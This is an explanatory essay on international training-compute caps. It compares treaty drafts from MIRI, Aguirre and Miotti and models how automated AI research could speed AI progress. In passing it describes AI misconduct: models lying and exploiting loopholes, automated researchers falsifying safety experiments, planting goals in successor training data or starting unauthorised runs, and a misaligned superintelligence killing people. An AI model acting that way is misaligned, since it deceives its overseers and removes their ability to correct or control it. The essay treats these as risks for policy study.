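# Which dangerous AI capability an international training-compute cap should prevent

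## Training-compute caps and the capabilities they might target

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. An international cap would be a treaty under which states enforce the limit on their own companies and laboratories and let outsiders check compliance. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, whose mechanisms are more alike than their purposes. Some drafters want to prevent AI that surpasses humans at everything. Others want to prevent AI that takes over AI research, copies itself from machine to machine, or helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. These aims may call for very different limits, so disputes over the size of the cap are partly about which capability it should prevent.

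### Counting training compute

Current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the network in tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to its speed.

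For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI training, lists the same figure.

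Many newer models are mixtures of experts, networks with many separate blocks of which only a few run for any one token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is built, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and enough to move a model across a legal threshold.

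The other way to count training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak FLOP/s, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That works out at about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, roughly the H100's peak rate at the usual precision. Real training runs achieve well below that rate and would take longer.

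Public figures for training compute normally cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but its whole development, including experiments, probably took more. A cap on single runs would not restrict such experiments as long as each stayed under the limit.

### Caps and triggers

A trigger threshold is also a level of training compute, but training above it stays legal. Developers who cross it take on duties, such as reporting the run or testing the model. The best-known compute thresholds in law are triggers.

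Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model above that threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The provider must also keep a record of how it estimated the compute, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. According to the Commission, the provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include loss of control over the model. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose.

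President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), as of October 2026 state laws in California and New York use the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's threshold remains 10^25.

Nobody has enacted a cap on this scale, so the examples come from proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would make training above a critical level illegal and, as far as possible, physically infeasible. MIRI's draft agreement combines monitoring from 10^22 FLOP with a ban above 10^24 FLOP. The ban threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's systemic-risk duties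 begin.

A cap requires compute to be a better measure of danger than a trigger does. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork and a few tests. A cap forbids the same model outright, with no second stage of review, and it allows any dangerous model that falls below the line unless another rule applies. Pistillo and colleagues favour compute thresholds, but as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny and not as an end in themselves, so their case for triggers does not by itself support caps.

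### Where existing models stand

The table sets the legal triggers beside some well-known models.

| Reference point | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 5 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| EU trigger | 10^25 | AI Act |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
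| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| California and New York triggers | 10^26 | state law |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

GPT-4 was the most capable public model of early 2023, but training runs of its size are no longer remarkable. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 such runs each month. Grok 4 has the highest published estimate of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the estimate relies on often vague public statements from xAI.

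In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. There appear to be no published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, only informal guesses, but some of these models have very likely passed Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, with figures as of November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that rate would raise the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware for such runs exists. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and the largest data centre on Epoch's dashboard has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. However, the industry trend is a poor guide to any one model, as GPT-5 showed by using less training compute than GPT-4.5.

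### Why treaty drafters count compute

Drafters of a treaty care about what an AI system can do, and they use training compute, measured in FLOP, only as a proxy for that. MIRI's authors write that they would ideally limit capability directly, but nobody can observe a model's capabilities until after training, and they think it may then be too late to contain a dangerous model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often discover what a model can do only once they have built it. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, tests are also limited because testers cannot look for failures they have not thought of.

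A developer has to choose the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips before training starts, so it can calculate the total compute in advance and is unlikely to exceed a limit by accident. A regulator can also refuse permission before the run begins.

Outsiders can also verify training compute, at least in principle, if they can inspect data centres. Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre holds and how long they have been running can calculate the most compute anyone could have used for training there. Without that access, estimates are much less certain. If a developer keeps its details secret, Epoch often has to infer training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch listed 33 models that it placed at or above 10^25 FLOP,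 and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out.

Large training runs are expensive, so a compute cap restricts a small number of rich organisations and leaves most academic groups and small firms unaffected, though a lower cap would affect more of them. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. Grok 4 used about five hundred times as much compute and, by Epoch's estimate, cost about five hundred times as much, which is consistent with MIRI's figure.

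A cap on training compute can help limit dangerous capabilities because, with methods and data held fixed, models trained with more compute are generally more capable.

### What the count misses

As methods and data improve, a given capability takes less compute to reach. The count is also a poor measure of what happens after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then carry out post-training, for example by reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good answers, and they can let the finished model reason at length before it replies. This reasoning uses compute when people run the model and adds nothing to its training total. These later steps can improve a model greatly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reviews OpenAI's own measurements and concludes that the company's progress from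 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. There are also accounting questions, such as whether to include the compute that one model uses to write training text for another.

The main difficulty in choosing a target is that people cannot tell from a FLOP total which abilities a model will have. Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" that link training compute to a model's average error in predicting text. MIRI researchers point out that this error can support a forecast only after someone has linked it to real-world abilities. They say nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

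OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting models' prediction error. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he wrote in November 2026, recommends measuring this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and at about 0.76 they began to produce new results in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better, though he has not named one. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods. A staff member of METR, which tests AI capabilities, called perplexity a much better measure than compute alone for this reason.

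A perplexity limit has drawbacks for a treaty, which Pachocki partly concedes. Perplexity leaves out gains from reasoning, and companies measure it on different texts. Inspectors would also need access to the model, whereas a compute limit requires access to the chips. Nor does a perplexity limit help in choosing which capability to target, since Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be.

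### Five candidate targets

The target capability of a cap is the dangerous ability that the cap exists to keep out of the world. Five candidates recur.

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess and mathematics but not at other cognitive tasks does not meet this definition.

People use "automated AI research" to mean AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. A system that chooses the experiments, runs them and uses the results to design its successor would qualify, but a coding assistant that speeds up a human team would not.

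Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. The resources might be money, stolen passwords or rented computers. A system can have this ability without ever using it.

AI help with biological and chemical weapons is assessed by uplift, the added chance of success that a person or group gains from an AI system compared with the other tools they have. The same model can therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift and a trained virologist hardly any.

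Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems to spy, steal or sabotage. People may direct the attack, or the AI system may carry it out by itself. OpenAI rates this capability separately from biological and chemical risk. Its staff retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might and found that the model still fell short of OpenAI's "High" level in both categories.

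Help with weapons is a misuse risk, meaning a risk that people use an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Superintelligence and autonomous replication come up mostly in discussions of loss of control, where the system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop it or undo the harm. Cyber capability raises both concerns, and to some degree so does automated AI research.

Existing proposals name different targets for a cap, so they do not settle which of these capabilities it should prevent. Researchers at MIRI mainly want to ensure that nobody ever trains a superintelligence "or an otherwise unacceptably dangerous AI", and they say that someone who feared job losses would have reason to hold all AI below the present frontier. Al Ramiah and colleagues list dangers from disinformation and cyberattacks to weapons and the permanent loss of human control, and propose one pause button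 for all of them. A limit low enough to stop whichever of these dangers arrives first would also forbid many models that pose none of the others, while a limit set for the most distant danger could let the rest through.

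## The case for stopping superintelligence only

The narrowest purpose a cap could serve is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. People who favour this aim take AI's other dangers seriously, but they argue that after a cyberattack, or even an engineered pandemic, society would still be able to change its laws and handle the next threat better, whereas a superintelligence beyond human control might leave nobody able to put things right.

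Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument as part of MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They list harms people could cause using AI as a tool, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks, novel biological weapons, police states, and wars that break out because new capabilities undermine deterrence. They write that these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that "humanity can probably survive them".

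Supporters of stopping only superintelligence think it is different because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training shapes a model's goals by automatically adjusting billions of parameters, and nobody can reliably identify the resulting goals from those parameters or edit them by hand. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. When a weak system misbehaves like this, its developer can retrain it. Humanity would get no second attempt with a misaligned superintelligence, which might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that takes no account of human survival.

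If that is right, a ban has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues compare their draft treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would fail if a single one were built anywhere.

### What to prohibit and what to manage

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, uses a similar argument to decide what treaties should cover and what national law should. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he separates the AI developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. The prohibited category is mainly a runaway to superintelligence, although in a footnote he adds systems that are dangerous by design, such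 as self-replicating ones. He argues that prohibitions need precise definitions and practical enforcement, and that they belong mostly at the international level because a developer can avoid a local ban by moving.

The managed category covers powerful general AI, which already exists and has many grey areas. For this category, Aguirre wants strong regulators, courts and licensing, which individual countries can run, with international standards later. A compute cap suits the prohibited category because a FLOP limit is about as precise as a legal definition can be. But regulators can't use a FLOP limit to tell a medical assistant from a weapons adviser, so it suits the managed category badly.

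Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains, falls between the two. Aguirre defines it as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. He does not want anyone to build full AGI until they can show it is safe, but he would enforce this mainly through liability and licensing, with the cap as a backstop. He expects people to get a lot of use from systems that lack one of the three properties, such as a general question-answering system that does not act on its own.

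### Three drafts

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the earliest of the three drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and would have required states to ban the development, possession and use of systems above it. The treaty would have made GPT-4 illegal, which was already on the market and was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

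Miotti's lower "Danger Threshold", at 10^21 FLOP, would require developers above it to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they take. States would review the moratorium figure at least once a year, since Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time. A new international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Governments could regulate anything below the thresholds by whatever criteria they like. The treaty also covers more than superintelligence, since its preamble names human misuse alongside uncontrolled AI and its bans extend to "other forms of highly dangerous" systems. Miotti gives no derivation for either figure.

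Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same 10^24 FLOP limit but proposed an agreement with many more provisions. Their legal definition of superintelligence is AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the agreement presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article I also forbids states to permit anything that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

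Under the draft, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that the developer uses only approved methods. The lower limit is meant to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to reach it. The proposal also says that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous.

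A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have open weights, so states cannot stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think states can stop large-scale further training. Their treaty's technical body could also exempt some projects from the ban, such as those on medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

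Aguirre sets his ban at 10^27 FLOP and adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system may run. The *Appendixes* to his essay count all the computation behind an output toward the total, including training, data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied text for a smaller one. They define running speed as the compute a system spends on its next output, divided by the time it takes. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them working as one system. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard could run at about fifteen times the limit.

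A training cap doesn't stop a developer from making a finished model more capable by giving it more computation to reason with, but a speed limit restricts this. Scher and colleagues propose no equivalent limit and acknowledge that the shift towards heavier reasoning could weaken their plan. Aguirre's limit on total computation also counts the computation used for earlier outputs that feed into later ones, up to the point where a human makes a significant change. A system running alone at full permitted speed would therefore use up the 10^27 FLOP total in about 116 days, even before counting its training.

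The version of MIRI's agreement that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP and the start of monitoring at 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists the same figures, and Aguirre's chapter still lists his original ones. The conference version also cites a late-2025 public statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

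Miotti's position has moved much further. He co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Its 2025 edition bans training above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times his original figure, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In June 2026, he argued for an outright international prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, and gave no compute figure. The aim of preventing superintelligence evidently does not determine a specific compute limit, even for one campaigner.

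| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Duties begin at (FLOP) | Limit on running speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | none |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | none |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

MIRI and Aguirre both want a cap to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's would allow a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's. Training Grok 4 used about half the compute that Aguirre would allow. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, his cap would stop only projects that cost more than about a billion dollars, compared with about a million for MIRI's.

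MIRI chose its limit of 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, because the amount of compute that superintelligence would take is unknown. Its researchers do not claim that the limit is close to that amount. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available before the agreement, is not enough. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard. The researchers believe that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but may be close to some dangerous capabilities, so they set the limit well below the frontier. They also allow for a delay of one or two years before any agreement takes effect, during which better methods would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable.

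Aguirre writes in a footnote that his proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was larger than the training compute of any AI system at the time, and that a larger or smaller cap might be justified as people learn how capability scales with compute. He does not present the figure as an estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence. He can set the initial cap that high because his plan does not depend on it to control systems trained with less compute.

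If those systems were highly autonomous, general and capable, all three together, their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Executives could face personal penalties, including criminal ones, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties, was safe, or used little enough compute. The compute limit for this exemption would be at most a tenth of the caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP.

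Aguirre would add licensing to the compute caps, with requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. Developers could train a system strong in only one without any conditions. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training, then pass independent audits and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to release. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and release would require guaranteed bounds on the risk and a kill switch that nobody could remove. Only models above the compute caps would be banned from the outset.

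The main disagreement is whether regulators could tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues think they could not, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, honest regulators would refuse every AGI licence, and licensing would become a second ban, enforced country by country. A regulator that mistakenly granted a licence could allow the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. But if regulators could judge safety reliably, MIRI's cap would forbid many useful models for little benefit.

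A higher cap is also easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect unconcealed data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Running at peak speed, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. MIRI accepts that larger runs are more noticeable and says it gave this little weight. Giving it little weight is defensible only if superintelligence might be possible with far less than 10^27 FLOP, which nobody can rule out.

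Neither figure is a measurement of danger, but growth in training compute has undermined Aguirre's more. His cap of 10^27 FLOP was larger than any existing training run when he proposed it. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, the largest run would pass it less than six months after Grok 4, so a state that adopted the cap now might have to halt work already under way. MIRI's figure was already below the largest training runs when it was proposed.

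### Superintelligence or any further advance

MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, and it distinguishes this from the goal of stopping any advance past the current frontier. The second goal requires a cap low enough that nobody could ever train a more capable model than those that existed before the agreement. MIRI hopes that AI becomes unacceptably dangerous only at some level above the best existing models, but it does not know how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution.

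For now, both goals require much the same cap. But if researchers showed that models somewhat beyond the frontier were safe, people who feared only superintelligence would have a reason to raise the cap, while people worried about jobs would want to keep it where it was.

Treaty members would need to agree early on why they are imposing a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a good condition for relaxing a limit must track whether the risk has fallen, which requires agreement on the reason for the limit. A treaty aimed only at superintelligence has an advantage here, because its members could relax the limit once they knew that such a system can be built safely. Scher and colleagues' conditions are less clear, because they suggest a years-long record of success in alignment research as one condition but add that leaders may also want progress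 on unemployment, concentration of power and misuse before they lift the restrictions.

A compute cap alone could not hold AI at the present frontier because, as Finke points out, better data and methods would keep improving models trained below any compute limit. MIRI's agreement therefore also restricts AI research.

### No test shows that superintelligence is near

Sceptics can reasonably ask why governments should forbid useful and mostly harmless models because of a system that nobody has built. No existing test shows that superintelligence is close. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares from which MIRI's proposal starts. To justify a treaty, its supporters have to show that superintelligence would be catastrophic, that a treaty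 is the best remedy, and that states need it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the last two claims far less fully than for the first.

Scher and colleagues reply that no one can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a clear warning could come too late. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is more invasive. Delay also lets chips spread to more places. Miotti adds that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

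They also argue that the probability does not have to be high. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they say that governments require strict safeguards against nuclear plant accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. But these estimates are opinions, because there is no record for superintelligence comparable to the component failure rates and past accidents that nuclear regulators can use. They are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they are little help in predicting when it might arrive.

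The reply defeats the idea that states should wait for a test to come back positive, but it is a weaker argument for a particular cap. The driver in the fog analogy already knows there is a cliff, which is part of what a sceptic disputes. Precaution alone also gives no reason to stop lowering the limit. A reader commenting on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The reader did not want a cap there, because nobody could enforce it, and suggested a plan that does not depend on enforcement at that level. In practice, how low a cap can go depends on whether it can be enforced and on the value of the AI it would forbid, and people who agree about the danger can weigh those differently.

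As evidence that danger is close, MIRI mentions that AI companies can no longer rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that AI seems to be speeding up work inside those companies. Both observations concern capabilities other than superintelligence, so they support a cap against AI help with weapons or automated AI research more directly than one against superintelligence.

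### Catastrophes below the cap

A cap meant only to stop superintelligence might permit every lesser catastrophe. Aguirre largely concedes this about his own cap. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool and says that, unless it is "quite low", it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute risks. This is because he set his cap above every model of its time, so it could not have prevented anything those models could do.

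Miotti's recent example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The US government responded with voluntary reviews of new models before release, and later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable 5. Miotti thinks these measures do not address the larger danger. No compute estimate for Mythos has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed it.

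Aguirre can reply that liability and licensing, rather than the cap, were supposed to prevent the lesser harms. MIRI can reply that its much lower cap would prevent many of them too. Scher and colleagues make this point when they write that people who are unconcerned about misalignment may still support a halt because it would reduce unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. But MIRI's reply works only because its cap is so low, and a treaty that raised the limit towards the true danger point for superintelligence would gradually lose these side benefits.

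Aguirre's reply assumes that national law is good enough, but his own argument for treaties casts some doubt on that. If developers can escape a ban on superintelligence by moving abroad, they can escape strict liability the same way. A pathogen designed with AI in a country with weak rules would not stay there, and an open-weight model can spread just as easily. Aguirre also admits that regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to enter into force after it was proposed, and he expects companies to oppose any effective rules. He favours liability partly because governments could introduce it sooner, but he expects lawsuits to take years and ordinary fines to be too small to matter, which is why he wants executives to be personally liable. He would eventually extend safety rules to the international level, but preventing pandemics seems to require international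 rules from the start.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI are less optimistic than Aguirre about managing lesser dangers. They expect AI to help create some technologies that are cheap to attack with and extremely hard to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Their case for putting superintelligence first therefore rests only on whether humanity would survive. That is a low standard, since humanity would survive even a pandemic that killed a tenth of all people. The argument justifies ranking superintelligence above the other dangers, but it does not show that a treaty should leave them out, especially those that cross borders as easily as a disease.

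Scher and colleagues make one clear exception for a lesser capability. They want to halt AI progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. Their cap would therefore have to prevent that kind of AGI too, even if superintelligence is the only final target.

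## The case for stopping automated AI research

One reason to stop AI before it can automate AI research is the fear that superintelligence would soon follow. Another is that a compute cap would no longer hold back other dangerous capabilities once AI could do this research. A cap limits how much computation developers put into a model, but not how well they use it. How quickly they learn to use it better depends largely on how much research people can do. If AI systems did the research instead, models could become much more capable while everyone obeyed the cap.

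In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI measure or control hardware. They expect rapid progress in software to make compute-based measures out of date for the leading developers. They do not propose a training cap, but if they are right, states that waited to adopt one until AI had clearly taken over AI research might find that it no longer worked.

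Automated research could also be dangerous in itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems that do most of a company's research could falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous goals in the training data of later models, or start unauthorised training runs. Governments would have less time to notice new abilities and prepare for them. A stolen or escaped model could keep improving after it left the company, so a leak that seemed harmless might become dangerous months or years later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors.

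Several groups have already singled out automated AI research. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other systems without explicit human approval and help. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) focuses on pacing automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development in a way outsiders could verify.

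### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop that can run while training compute stays the same:

1. Researchers find a way to get more capability from a given amount of training compute, so algorithmic efficiency rises.
2. The developer uses the improvement to train a more capable model with no more compute than before.
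3. The new model does more of the research than the old one could, or does it better.
4. With more research effort available, the developer looks for the next improvement, and the loop starts again.

A better model does not give a company more researchers if people do all the research, but if AI does all of it, the research workforce can grow very quickly. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years, the number of copies could be many millions.

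Ten million of those copies might at first do only as much research as a few thousand people, because the first AI systems to match experts might have to reason for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. But they would need less reasoning as efficiency improved, and soon AI could be doing far more research than people do.

A machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less time than the one before. That time gets shorter with more researchers and longer as the problems get harder.

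### When progress speeds up

The variable r measures which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done on the problem so far. Software efficiency is a little broader than algorithmic efficiency because it also includes how efficiently a model runs.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do that work, so they finish in about 0.71 times as long.

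If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes four times as much work as the one before, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | 4 times | 1.41 times |
| Number of AI researchers, compared with before | 2 times | 2 times |
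| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 2 times | 0.71 times |
| First four doublings, if the first takes 30 days | 30, 60, 120 and 240 days | 30, 21, 15 and 11 days |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. With r at 2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within about 102 days. Physical limits would prevent this by eventually lowering r, but nobody knows how much AI could improve before reaching them.

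A compute cap could become much less effective even if software progress were slowing down. Forethought calculates that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. If training efficiency improved by the same factor, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start would take 10^24 at the end.

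### What the estimates of r support

Forethought relies on Epoch AI's estimates of r, which compare efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

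These figures come from years when researchers' computing power kept growing, so they could run more experiments and look for methods that worked only at the new scale. A fixed supply of chips would take away both advantages. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, the two values in the table. Progress would slow down at 0.5 and lead to an explosion at 2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree so much because earlier studies used flawed data and models. Davidson and Tom Houlden model the process in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but they draw heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson, so their paper is not fully independent evidence.

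Cunningham and colleagues count both people and computing power as research inputs. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the return to research at about 1, the boundary. They then ask how strong the loop is now, while AI does only part of the research.

For this they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of effective research, which requires each point to add about 15%.

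They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. This comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and from a 16-point rise in Claude's score since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about half, so by this measure AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

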